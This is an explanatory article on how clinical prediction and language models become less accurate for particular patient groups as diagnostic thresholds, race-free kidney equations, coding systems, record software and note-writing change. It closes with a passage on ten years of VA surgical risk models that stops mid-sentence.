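# How Clinical AI Models Become Less Accurate for Some Patient Groups as Records and Medical Practice Change

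## What the models do and how a subgroup's loss of accuracy is measured

Clinical AI models are computer programs that find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to new ones. After a model is trained, doctors begin to write their notes differently, hospitals adopt new diagnosis codes and treatments, and the mix of patients shifts. A model that nobody adjusts for these changes tends to lose accuracy. The loss can be larger for women than for men, or for one racial, age or income group than for another, even while the model's overall accuracy looks steady. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) observed in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that healthcare still relies mostly on models that stay fixed between occasional updates. A frozen model is one that is never changed after its first training.

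### Prediction models, language models and health records

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will develop one within a stated time. For example, doctors across Europe use SCORE2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, smoking habit, blood pressure and cholesterol. Its developers fitted it to four European regions according to their average level of risk (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). Some prediction models are short regression formulas, while others combine hundreds of decision trees or use neural networks.

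A clinical language model takes in text and produces text or numbers. A hospital doctor might give it ten pages of notes on a patient and ask for a half-page summary to send to the family doctor. The model converts words into word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or longer text by how they are used in the training text. When the output is a yes or no, or a probability, researchers can score it the same way they score a prediction model's output. Free text is harder to score because somebody has to grade the answers.

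Both kinds of model use the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's or clinic's digital record of a patient's vital signs, test results, prescriptions, procedures, diagnosis codes and written notes. At one hospital, trained staff read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). A code therefore depends on what a clinician noticed and wrote down, and an illness that nobody tested for gets no code. The coding system also changed, from about 13,000 codes in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases to about 68,000 in the tenth (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*).

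MIMIC is a family of public, de-identified databases of patients at one Boston hospital. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2022, according to its distributor, PhysioNet. *M3* (2026), a paper on querying clinical data with conversational models, puts the number of patients at about 365,000. The curators shift every patient's dates to protect privacy, but they give the approximate true years of admission so that researchers can study changes in medical practice.

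Studies use "sex" and "gender" loosely for the same entry in the record. Johnson and colleagues label the MIMIC field "administrative gender", while Fernández-Narro and colleagues, using the same database, write "gender". Below, "sex" means the recorded field, whatever a source calls it.

### Measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the standard measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Doctors act when the predicted risk is at or above a chosen value, called the decision threshold. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. At that threshold, the women divided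 as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (predicted risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460 (64%). A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the model then flags more patients both with and without the outcome. The same table also gives accuracy in the narrow sense, which is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly (79%), and positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (72%).

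AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

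Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. The simplest check is the O:E ratio, which is the observed number of outcomes divided by the expected number (the sum of the predicted risks). ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, because 434 tumours were malignant and its predicted risks added up to about 353. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates risk. Errors can cancel out, so a model with a ratio of 1 may still give risks that are too low for the sickest patients and too high for the healthiest. The integrated calibration index prevents this cancellation by averaging the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk over all patients. Its ideal value is 0.

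A changing O:E ratio can also be hard to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny monitored a score that predicts hospital readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and saw a possible downward trend in the ratio in the last year of monitoring. Fewer readmissions than expected could mean that care had improved or that the model had gone out of date.

Recalibration means adjusting a model's predicted risks without changing how it uses its inputs. The standard method keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve AUROC, but it moves some patients across the threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, whose predicted risks had been too low, sensitivity rose and specificity fell.

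### Kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X). Around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, patterns of telehealth and office visits changed among US veterans, and with them the inputs to a national risk score, as Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found.
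- **Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y). A model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, meets label shift when doctors move it from hospital clinics to general practice, where fewer of the patients have a clot.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). After vaccination against Covid-19, the same symptoms and chest scan at admission no longer implied the same risk of severe disease.

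The thrombosis and Covid-19 cases come from Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, who call label shift "prior probability shift". Terms vary between papers, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, treat label shift and concept shift as the same thing. The strict definitions also require that covariate shift leave P(Y|X) unchanged and that label shift leave P(X|Y) unchanged. Under label shift, then, patients with the disease look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. Wan and colleagues drop such conditions because several shifts often happen together. For the veterans' score, for example, the share of patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period in which the inputs changed.

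The strict definitions are still useful for predicting which measures will get worse. Suppose an outcome becomes half as common, falling from 10% of patients to 5%, and nothing else changes. By Bayes' rule, patients whose findings used to indicate a 20% risk now have a risk of about 11%. A frozen model still predicts 20%, so its calibration gets worse, but its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't change. In the thrombosis case, sensitivity and specificity both fell in general practice. Label shift alone cannot explain that, so the patients with clots, or those without, must also have differed from the hospital's.

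### Subgroup gaps and fairness drift

A subgroup gap is the difference in one performance measure between two patient groups at a given time. In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues subtract the advantaged group's value from the disadvantaged group's, so the ideal gap is 0. Fairness drift is a change in a subgroup gap over time, whether the gap widens or narrows. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) gave an early definition of it as differential drift in performance across subpopulations.

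An overall figure can hide such drift. In a hypothetical example, 900 men and 100 women have some outcome, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% in both groups flags 720 of the men and 80 of the women. Some years later, among another 900 men and 100 women with the outcome, sensitivity is still 80% for men but has fallen to 60% for women, so the model flags 720 men and 60 women, or 780 of the 1,000 patients. Overall sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 78%, while the number of women the model misses has doubled from 20 to 40.

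The arithmetic is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = 0.9 × men's sensitivity + 0.1 × women's sensitivity

A fall of 20 points among women therefore lowers the overall figure by only 2 points. Each group's weight is its share of the patients who have the outcome, so women could make up half of a clinic's patients and still count for only a tenth of the overall figure. Between two such sets of patients, random variation alone would typically move the overall figure by almost 2 points, so anyone who watched only that figure would have little reason to investigate. The figure for women would typically move by about 6 points by chance, and a fall of 20 is well beyond that.

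If the men's sensitivity also falls to 60%, the gap closes, but the model misses 180 more men than before and no woman is better off. A gap can narrow because the model got worse for the better-served group, and only the separate values for each group show whether this has happened.

Different measures can also disagree about whether a gap has grown, because outcome rates differ between groups while one threshold applies to everyone. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) illustrates this with two groups of 100 people, one with an outcome rate of 20% and the other with 30%. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups, 50% of the people it flags in the 20% group have the outcome, compared with 63% in the 30% group. For a flag to indicate the same risk in both groups, the test would need higher sensitivity and much lower specificity in the 30% group, with false alarms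 for about 39% of the people without the outcome instead of 20%. When outcome rates differ, only a perfect test can have the same error rates in both groups and also flag people at the same risk.

For this reason, one gap between groups can narrow over time while another widens. Suppose men have the higher outcome rate, so more men than women have predicted risks near or above the threshold. At the start, the O:E ratio is 1.0 for men and 0.8 for women, and specificity is 70% for men and 85% for women. Then fuller coding of men's illnesses raises their predicted risks until their O:E ratio is also 0.8, and the extra false alarms lower their specificity to 60%. The calibration gap has disappeared and the specificity gap has widened from 15 points to 25, although no woman's prediction changed. A pneumonia model in Davis, Dorn and colleagues' study of veterans' surgery showed a similar pattern,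 as its calibration gap between the sexes narrowed and its accuracy gap widened.

A performance gap between groups does not by itself prove that a model is badly made. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose data differ. They use the vocabulary of dataset shift to describe differences between groups at one time. If groups differ only in their inputs, a single model can be the best one for all of them, and adding group membership as an input brings no benefit. If the relation between inputs and outcome differs between groups, a model that uses group membership should predict better. In both cases, the best predictions are well calibrated within each group, but sensitivity and specificity generally differ.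 These results assume that the records represent the patients properly. If the records selectively leave out some patients, a comparison between groups can be misleading whether or not it shows a gap.

The measure that deserves most attention depends on the decision being made. Paulus and Kent argue that when a patient and a doctor are considering an operation, both want the most accurate risk estimate possible. Interests diverge when a hospital uses the score to ration places in a programme that could help more people than it can take. If the model has low sensitivity for a group, that group then loses places that its sickest members need.

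## Why changes in records and practice affect some groups more than others

A subgroup gap can change even when the model and patients' health stay the same. A change in how doctors or hospitals diagnose, measure or record something is enough, if it matters more for one group than for another. Researchers have measured how several such changes affected overall performance, but they have seldom split the results by group, so the effect on a subgroup gap is often inferred from what changed in the records.

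### Diagnostic thresholds and heart attacks in women

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors diagnose a heart attack when troponin rises or falls with at least one value above an upper limit, and symptoms, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or imaging also suggest a poor blood supply to the heart. The limit is the 99th percentile in healthy people, the level that only one in a hundred exceeds. Healthy women have less troponin than healthy men. For the test used in a large Scottish trial, the 99th percentile is 16 nanograms per litre in women, 34 in men and 26 in both sexes combined. A woman with a level of 20 therefore exceeds the limit for women but not the combined limit.

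In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), two cardiologists independently judged the cases of 1,126 patients at a UK heart centre. With separate troponin limits for women and men, the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%, according to the review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*.

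The far larger Scottish trial, reported in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019), followed 48,282 patients at ten hospitals. The hospitals switched, at randomly assigned times, from an older test with one limit to a more sensitive test with separate limits for women and men. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout the trial, so the researchers could apply both rules to the same people. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* (Kimenai, Lindahl and colleagues, 2020) used a nationwide Swedish heart registry to compare patients admitted before and after the same kind of switch, and found different results.

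| Old rule → new rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland: patients with troponin above the limit | 3,521 → 4,991 | 5,068 → 5,369 |
| Scotland: heart attacks caused by a clot in a diseased artery | 1,609 → 2,010 | 2,904 → 3,018 |
| Sweden: share of patients discharged with a heart attack diagnosis | 41.9% → 53.4% | 43.8% → 53.6% |

In Scotland, the number of patients above the limit rose by 42% among women and 6% among men. In Sweden, heart attack diagnoses rose by 11.5 percentage points among women and 9.8 among men, so the sexes barely differed. The Swedish patients were already in coronary care units, and the later patients differed from the earlier ones. For example, the share with high blood pressure rose from 50% to 62%. The Scottish comparison is better evidence of the limit's own effect, but the Swedish one is closer to the conditions in which a model would be used, because a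 hospital's patients and habits change along with its tests.

The shift is also still under way. The international definition of a heart attack recommended separate limits in 2018, but *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, which describes the design of a trial of a lower limit for women, noted that doctors commonly used a single one. In August 2026, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) made separate limits part of the definition. Hospitals that still use a shared limit will presumably switch at different dates, so the change could affect a model that serves several hospitals several times.

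Recorded heart attacks become more common among women, which is label shift in a loose sense. Strict label shift would also require the findings among diagnosed patients to stay the same, but the newly diagnosed patients in Scotland had signs of poor blood supply on their ECGs less often than the others. There is also concept shift, because a woman with the same findings is now more likely to receive the diagnosis.

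The effect on a prediction model's accuracy for women is inferred from these figures. The closest direct measurement is of a simple rule, and it doesn't separate women from men. The rule classed patients as low-risk if their troponin level on arrival was below 5, both before and after three Scottish hospitals switched from one sensitive troponin test to another in October 2021. *Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification* (Li, Boeddinghaus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients below that level fell from 57.3% to 17.6%, and the share sent home after a single test fell from 47% to 30%. The rule had become more cautious. Among patients it classed as low-risk after the switch, 0.2% had a serious heart problem or died of one within a year, compared with 0.8% before.

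### Whether the model got worse or the old labels were wrong

A new limit can make a model less well calibrated for one group than for another. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 women and 10,000 men with chest pain. Under the old limit, doctors recorded heart attacks in 4% of the women and 8% of the men, and a frozen model predicted exactly those rates. Under the new limit, the recorded rate rises to 6% for women and stays at 8% for men.

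| | Heart attacks the model expects | Heart attacks recorded under the new limit | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Men | 800 | 800 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1.17 |

All three ratios were 1.0 before the change. Now the men's predictions are still right on average, but the women's are a third too low. The overall ratio of 1.17 could be misread as a moderate underestimate for everybody. The model's sensitivity for women could also fall. If it used to flag 300 of the 400 women with a recorded heart attack, and it flags only 80 of the 200 additional women because their signs are milder, its sensitivity for women drops from 75% to 63%.

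Yet the model gives every woman the same risk as before. If the 200 additional cases should have counted as heart attacks even under the old limit, the model underestimated women's risk from the start, and the old ratio of 1.0 showed only that its predictions matched incomplete diagnoses. A hospital could check this by applying the new limit to past patients' blood results. If that also gives 600 heart attacks per 10,000 women, the ratio was 1.5 all along, and there is a subgroup gap but no fairness drift. The check needs blood results that are precise at low levels, which older tests often could not provide. The Scottish researchers had these because their laboratories ran both tests.

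The findings suggest that the old labels were partly wrong. Independent doctors reviewed the records of women identified only by the new rule and agreed on a diagnosis in 1,270 cases. About a third of these women had a heart attack caused by a clot, and another 15% had one brought on by a different illness. The remaining 53% had heart muscle damage that did not come from a poor blood supply, so they had not had a heart attack. A hospital that labelled every woman above the new limit as a heart attack patient would catch the missed cases but add a larger number of false ones.

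Nobody can settle the matter by comparing the limit with a perfect test because, as Mills and colleagues point out, there is no gold standard for diagnosing a heart attack that is independent of troponin. They therefore base the limit on healthy people. Patients' later health does not settle the matter either. Among women with troponin above the limit, the share who had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year was 18% before the switch and 17% after it. The extra diagnoses may have made little difference, but doctors also treated women less than men. After the switch, 15% of women above the limit had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 34% of men.

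The model has become less accurate for doctors who want to know how likely a woman is to receive the diagnosis under today's definition. Researchers can also see from the new limit that the model was already misestimating women's true risk, by an amount that depends on how many of the added diagnoses were correct.

Missed diagnoses also affect what a model learns in training. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) estimated from a 2020 US household survey that women who had had a heart attack were less likely than men to report a diagnosis. In an experiment with medical images described in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy fell more for the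 group with the false labels when the groups were easy to tell apart. It did not fall significantly when the images gave little clue to a person's group, because the model learned from the other group's correct labels.

Most heart attack models receive the patient's sex as an input, so if doctors missed heart attacks in women, the models are likely to learn that women's risk is lower than it is. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about which patients doctors missed. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), a correction for uneven diagnosis moved a model's ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) from about 1.44 to about 1.0, the value at which the predicted total matches the observed total.

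### Formulas that used race

Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove from the blood, and use an equation to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute (eGFR). The standard US equation from 2009, CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black. The 2021 version has no race term, and its developers adjusted the other numbers to compensate.

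For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 63 if his record lists him as Black and 54 if it does not. The 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases. Values below 60 count as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the new equation moves a man recorded as Black into that range. A man not recorded as Black stays in the range, with a slightly better value.

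Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020 to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that every US laboratory adopt the new equation immediately. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* explains that one reason was that the race term had made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and had delayed their care. The new equation reached different records at different times. The Veterans Administration required it from April 2022 and the national transplant network from July 2022. By late October 2022, about 70% of recent laboratory reports in one database of 167 million patients used the new equation.

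Those dates come from *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, an article that opposes the change. Its main statistical objection is that, under the new equation, an eGFR of 75 corresponds to a different measured kidney function in Black patients than in others, whereas under the old equation it meant about the same in both. A review of studies, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, gives this objection some support, since it found that the refitted equation kept a modest bias. The review also describes an alternative, equations based on the blood protein cystatin C, which were about equally accurate whatever the patient's race.

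Under the new equation, Black patients' recorded values fall and other patients' values rise a little, although nobody's kidneys have changed. For a frozen model, this is covariate shift in different directions for different groups. It is also concept shift, because a given value now belongs to a patient with different kidney function than before. A model that was well calibrated on the old values would predict more illness for Black patients than occurs, and their O:E ratio would drop below 1. National totals would not reveal this. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that applying the new equation to 246.6 million people in the United States lowers the estimated number with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 to 26.9 million.

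Switching to the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which omits race and ethnicity, had almost no effect on the estimates from one family of heart risk models. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* covers 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. The new equation lowered eGFR among Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, and slightly more of them met the definition of kidney disease. But risk estimates were virtually identical under the two equations, whether they came from SCORE2, the European heart risk model, or from a version that adds kidney disease as an input. Kidney function is only one of the second model's inputs, and the participants were aged 70 or younger and came from the city's general population. The result may not hold for a model that depends mainly on eGFR, such as one that predicts kidney failure.

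A new equation can also change who is included in a study. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* used patient data from 2009 to 2018 and kept the 2009 equation for its main analysis because doctors at the time had based their decisions on it. The paper warns that the 2021 equation could move patients between disease stages and so change which patients are studied.

Removing race from a laboratory equation does not change models that have their own race term. One score for the risk of death in hospital from heart failure is based on data from about 40,000 patients admitted between January 2005 and June 2007. It gives a Black patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient who is not Black. Hospitals still use it, according to *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026).

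### Codes and record software

In 2008, the Boston hospital whose patients make up the MIMIC databases replaced the record system in its intensive care units. The old software stored heart rate under item number 211 and the new software stored it under 220045. Every other measurement got a new number too, so those inputs were empty for a model trained on the old numbers.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences in 21,877 intensive care stays for which they had obtained the true years of care. They trained models on data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit, then tested them on later years. The AUROC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year, even though the researchers retrained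 the model every year on all earlier data. When clinical experts first merged the 181 raw measurements into 68 medical concepts, so that both heart rate numbers became "heart rate", the largest fall was 0.06. For predicting a stay of more than three days, the merging reduced the largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

This was covariate shift caused by software. The random forest looked much steadier when the researchers mixed all years before dividing the patients into training and test sets, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with an average of 0.76 on future years. Tests that ignore dates are still normal practice. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, reviewed the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found none that took time into account.

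Although the new item numbers applied to every patient, Nestor and colleagues found that results for smaller groups were more erratic and generally deteriorated more in later years. Sample size explains much of this. Their data contain roughly 1,800 stays a year, with a death rate of 7.4%, or about 135 deaths a year. A group that accounts for 5% of admissions would contribute about seven. One of their neural networks began to recover after about two years of data from the new software, but those data would include only about fourteen deaths from such a group.

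Group size may not be the only reason. The same type of network deteriorated more slowly for privately insured patients than for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income people in the US, even though insurance type was not one of its inputs. The researchers did not establish why, and they warned that results for the smallest insurance groups were unreliable. They also plotted performance separately for women and men but drew no conclusion about a sex difference.

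A change of coding system can have a similar effect. US hospitals switched to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in October 2015. A frozen model that takes the old codes as inputs cannot use the new ones until somebody translates them, and one old code may correspond to many new ones. The change would affect a group more if the codes for its typical illnesses were harder to translate, but this is an inference.

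Changes in how records are coded can have a large effect on a model's overall accuracy. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) tested predictions of five-year survival for 457,695 lung cancer patients in a US cancer registry. AUROC jumped in 1983, when the registry introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and again in 1988, when a more detailed set replaced them. When the registry removed the detailed codes in 2003, AUROC dropped for models trained only on the latest four years. Models trained on all earlier years largely avoided the drop because they had also learned to predict survival without those codes. The study did not compare patient groups.

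The next change to heart attack codes will particularly affect women. Heart attacks caused by a tear in the wall of a heart artery are much more common in women. The previous definition put these cases in a mixed category with heart attacks caused by other illnesses. *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, 2026) moves them to the main category and proposes a separate diagnosis code for each mechanism. Zaman, Makarious and colleagues expect the codes to make these cases visible in health statistics for the first time. If the World Health Organization accepts the proposal, the label shift for a model that predicts the main category will probably be larger in women than in men.

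### Who counts as a member of a group

Hospitals also change how they record sex, gender and race. In 2024, for example, the US Office of Management and Budget added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category to the federal standard for race data, which had previously counted these people as white. Recording methods also differ between places. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) used skin disease records in which US clinicians had mostly entered the patient's sex, while Colombian patients had reported their own.

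A change of this kind can alter the measured gap between groups without changing any prediction. Suppose 200 patients recorded as Black have some outcome and a model flags 160 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 100 patients with the outcome have no recorded race, and the model flags 50. The hospital then starts asking patients their race directly, and 50 of those 100 patients, including 25 the model had flagged, say they are Black. Sensitivity for patients recorded as Black is now 185 out of 250, or 74%. As in the heart attack example, the model has not changed and the earlier figure was misleading.

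If a model uses race or sex as an input, correcting that entry also changes the model's predictions, so the correction is a covariate shift. Correcting race can also affect a model that has no race input. Under the 2009 kidney equation, a corrected race entry changed a patient's eGFR by 16%, and any model that used eGFR received the new value. These effects follow from arithmetic, but their size in a working model has to be inferred. It depends on how many patients a hospital reclassifies and whether the model performed unusually well or badly for those patients.

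### Notes and AI scribes

Clinical notes change as medicine changes, for instance when clinical trials include more women, and as doctors adopt new ways of writing. One new way is to use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Its notes can differ from a doctor's in length, wording and choice of detail. A model that was trained on doctors' notes and has not been updated since then receives text unlike its training data, a change known as covariate shift.

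The shift could also differ by sex, and heart attacks are again an example. Women with a suspected heart attack are more likely than men to have nausea, breathlessness or pain between the shoulder blades, and Mills and colleagues note that doctors less often recognise these additional symptoms as signs of heart trouble. A doctor in a hurry may leave them out of the note. If a scribe writes down everything the patient mentions, women's notes would gain more content than men's. Notes could instead lose content for patients whose speech the program transcribes poorly. Both effects are inferences. Researchers could test them directly by comparing a model's output on the doctor's note with its output on the scribe's note from the same consultation.

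Notes can also supply the outcome a model learns to predict. For example, researchers sometimes count a patient as having heart disease if certain phrases appear in the notes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that gender can skew such labels, since women may have different symptoms and be diagnosed later than men. A new way of writing notes would then change the recorded outcome as well as the inputs, and could change them more for some groups than for others.

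### Why a fair model can become unfair in a new setting

Schrouff and colleagues developed a method for finding which parts of the data have changed when a subgroup gap widens. It starts with a diagram of causes. In their hospital example, age and sex influence a patient's other illnesses, these influence treatment, and all of them influence test results and length of stay. They add a variable S for the setting, which is 0 where the model was trained and 1 where it is used. An arrow from S to another variable means that this variable differs between the settings even among patients who are alike in everything that causes it.

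The arrows determine which properties of a model carry over from one setting to another. A is the patient's group, and X and Y are again the inputs and the outcome. The gaps in sensitivity and specificity between groups stay the same if P(X|Y, A) does, meaning that patients in the same group with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both settings. The error rate among patients with identical inputs stays the same if P(Y|X) does. When S affects several variables at once, neither condition is likely to hold.

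To test for an arrow, the researchers reweight the patients so that the causes of a variable have the same distribution in both settings, then check whether the variable's average still differs. When they tried the method on random halves of a single dataset, which differ only by chance, it gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended.

One study used MIMIC patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. A model was trained on 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma intensive care units to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. It was then tested on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units, where the difference in accuracy between women and men grew from about 1% to 2.7%. Both groups of patients came from the same years, so this was not a change over time. The groups differed in the type of unit, and therefore in why the patients were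 there.

The gap between age groups was about 7% in both the general and the cardiac units, but its size alone does not show that the groups affected were different. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups for which the model performed worse in the general units, and among those for which it performed better in the cardiac units.

The tests linked the setting directly to several variables in the diagram. Men made up 50% of the patients in the general units and 65% in the cardiac units. Five of the 30 other illnesses differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and treatments differed too. But length of stay did not differ significantly between the two types of unit for patients with the same age, sex, illnesses and treatments. The wider gap may therefore have come from differences in the mix of patients and treatments, rather than in how these relate to length of stay.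 However, the tests could have missed a real difference, and the model did not include the reason for admission, which the researchers believe influences every other variable in the diagram.

In a second example, a model for diagnosing skin conditions was trained on data from US patients and then tested on patients from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from about 1% to 13%. The setting affected the patients' ages, the frequency of skin conditions and the photographs themselves.

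The researchers also tried to repair the hospital model before moving it, by adjusting its predictions so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there shrank from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, the adjusted model had a gap of 11.4%, larger than that of the unadjusted model.

The same diagram can describe change over time if S stands for the period before or after some date. A new troponin limit then adds an arrow from S to the outcome, a new kidney equation or record system adds one to the inputs, and new race categories add one to group membership. Several of these arrows tend to appear together. In the Swedish hospitals that changed their troponin test, the share of patients who had an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries also rose, from 45.2% to 62.5%, and Kimenai and colleagues attributed much of the change in care to trends largely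 unrelated to the test. A hospital that sees women's O:E ratio rise in such a period cannot tell from the ratio alone how much of the rise is due to the new limit. To find out, it would have to apply the old and new limits to the same patients, as the Scottish trial did.

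## Ten years of surgical risk predictions for US veterans

Davis and colleagues (2025) studied how gaps in the performance of surgical risk models between patient groups changed over time at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They kept the models fixed and had enough patients to measure each group separately every few months. The study covers 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients between 2013 and 2023. It appears to be the longest direct observation of fairness drift in clinical models. Some gaps widened over the decade, while others narrowed or held steady. Recalibrating the models for the patient population as a whole reduced some gaps, left others unchanged and made at least one larger.

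### Two versions of each model

Surgeons already use a calculator, published by the American College of Surgeons, that estimates a patient's risk of 13 complications after an operation. It is meant to help patients and surgeons decide whether to go ahead. Davis and colleagues built similar models for three of these outcomes within 30 days of the operation: death, unplanned readmission to hospital and pneumonia. They used similar inputs from before surgery, such as the type of procedure, other illnesses, vital signs and earlier use of care, and left out race and ethnicity.

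The researchers trained a random forest for each outcome on 70% of the operations from 2013, used another 10% to tune it, and kept the remaining 20% to measure its starting performance. They then applied the models to 1,567,321 operations from January 2014 to September 2023. Every quarter, they measured performance for all patients together, for women and men, and for Black and White patients. Other racial groups were too small to follow.

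Each model had a frozen version and a maintained version. In the maintained version, a drift detector raised an alarm when calibration for all patients together got worse, and a testing procedure then chose the mildest recalibration that would help. Over the ten years, the death model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The process never retrained the forests and did not consider sex or race. Davis and colleagues chose this design because it reflects current practice, in which a hospital maintains one model for all patients.

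All three models were recalibrated in 2014, the first year of monitoring. Some of these early corrections may have fixed errors in the original fit rather than drift. In the 2013 test data, for example, the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% more cases than occurred.

### Who was worse served at the start

The models flagged a patient when the predicted risk reached 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission or 3.7% for pneumonia. The researchers picked these thresholds because they gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity across all patients. The table gives the gaps in the 2013 test data in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive gap means the figure was higher for women than for men, or for Black patients than for White patients.

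| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men: accuracy | +12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | +9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | +9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) |
| Women minus men: specificity | +12.5 (11.2 to 13.8) | +11.4 (9.7 to 13.1) | +9.3 (8.1 to 10.5) |
| Women minus men: sensitivity | +8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
| Black minus White: accuracy | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
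| Black minus White: specificity | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.6) | +1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Black minus White: sensitivity | +5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | +2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | +3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) |

The accuracy figures are easy to misread as showing that the models worked better for women. When an outcome is rare, accuracy is almost the same thing as specificity. About 1% of these patients died, so

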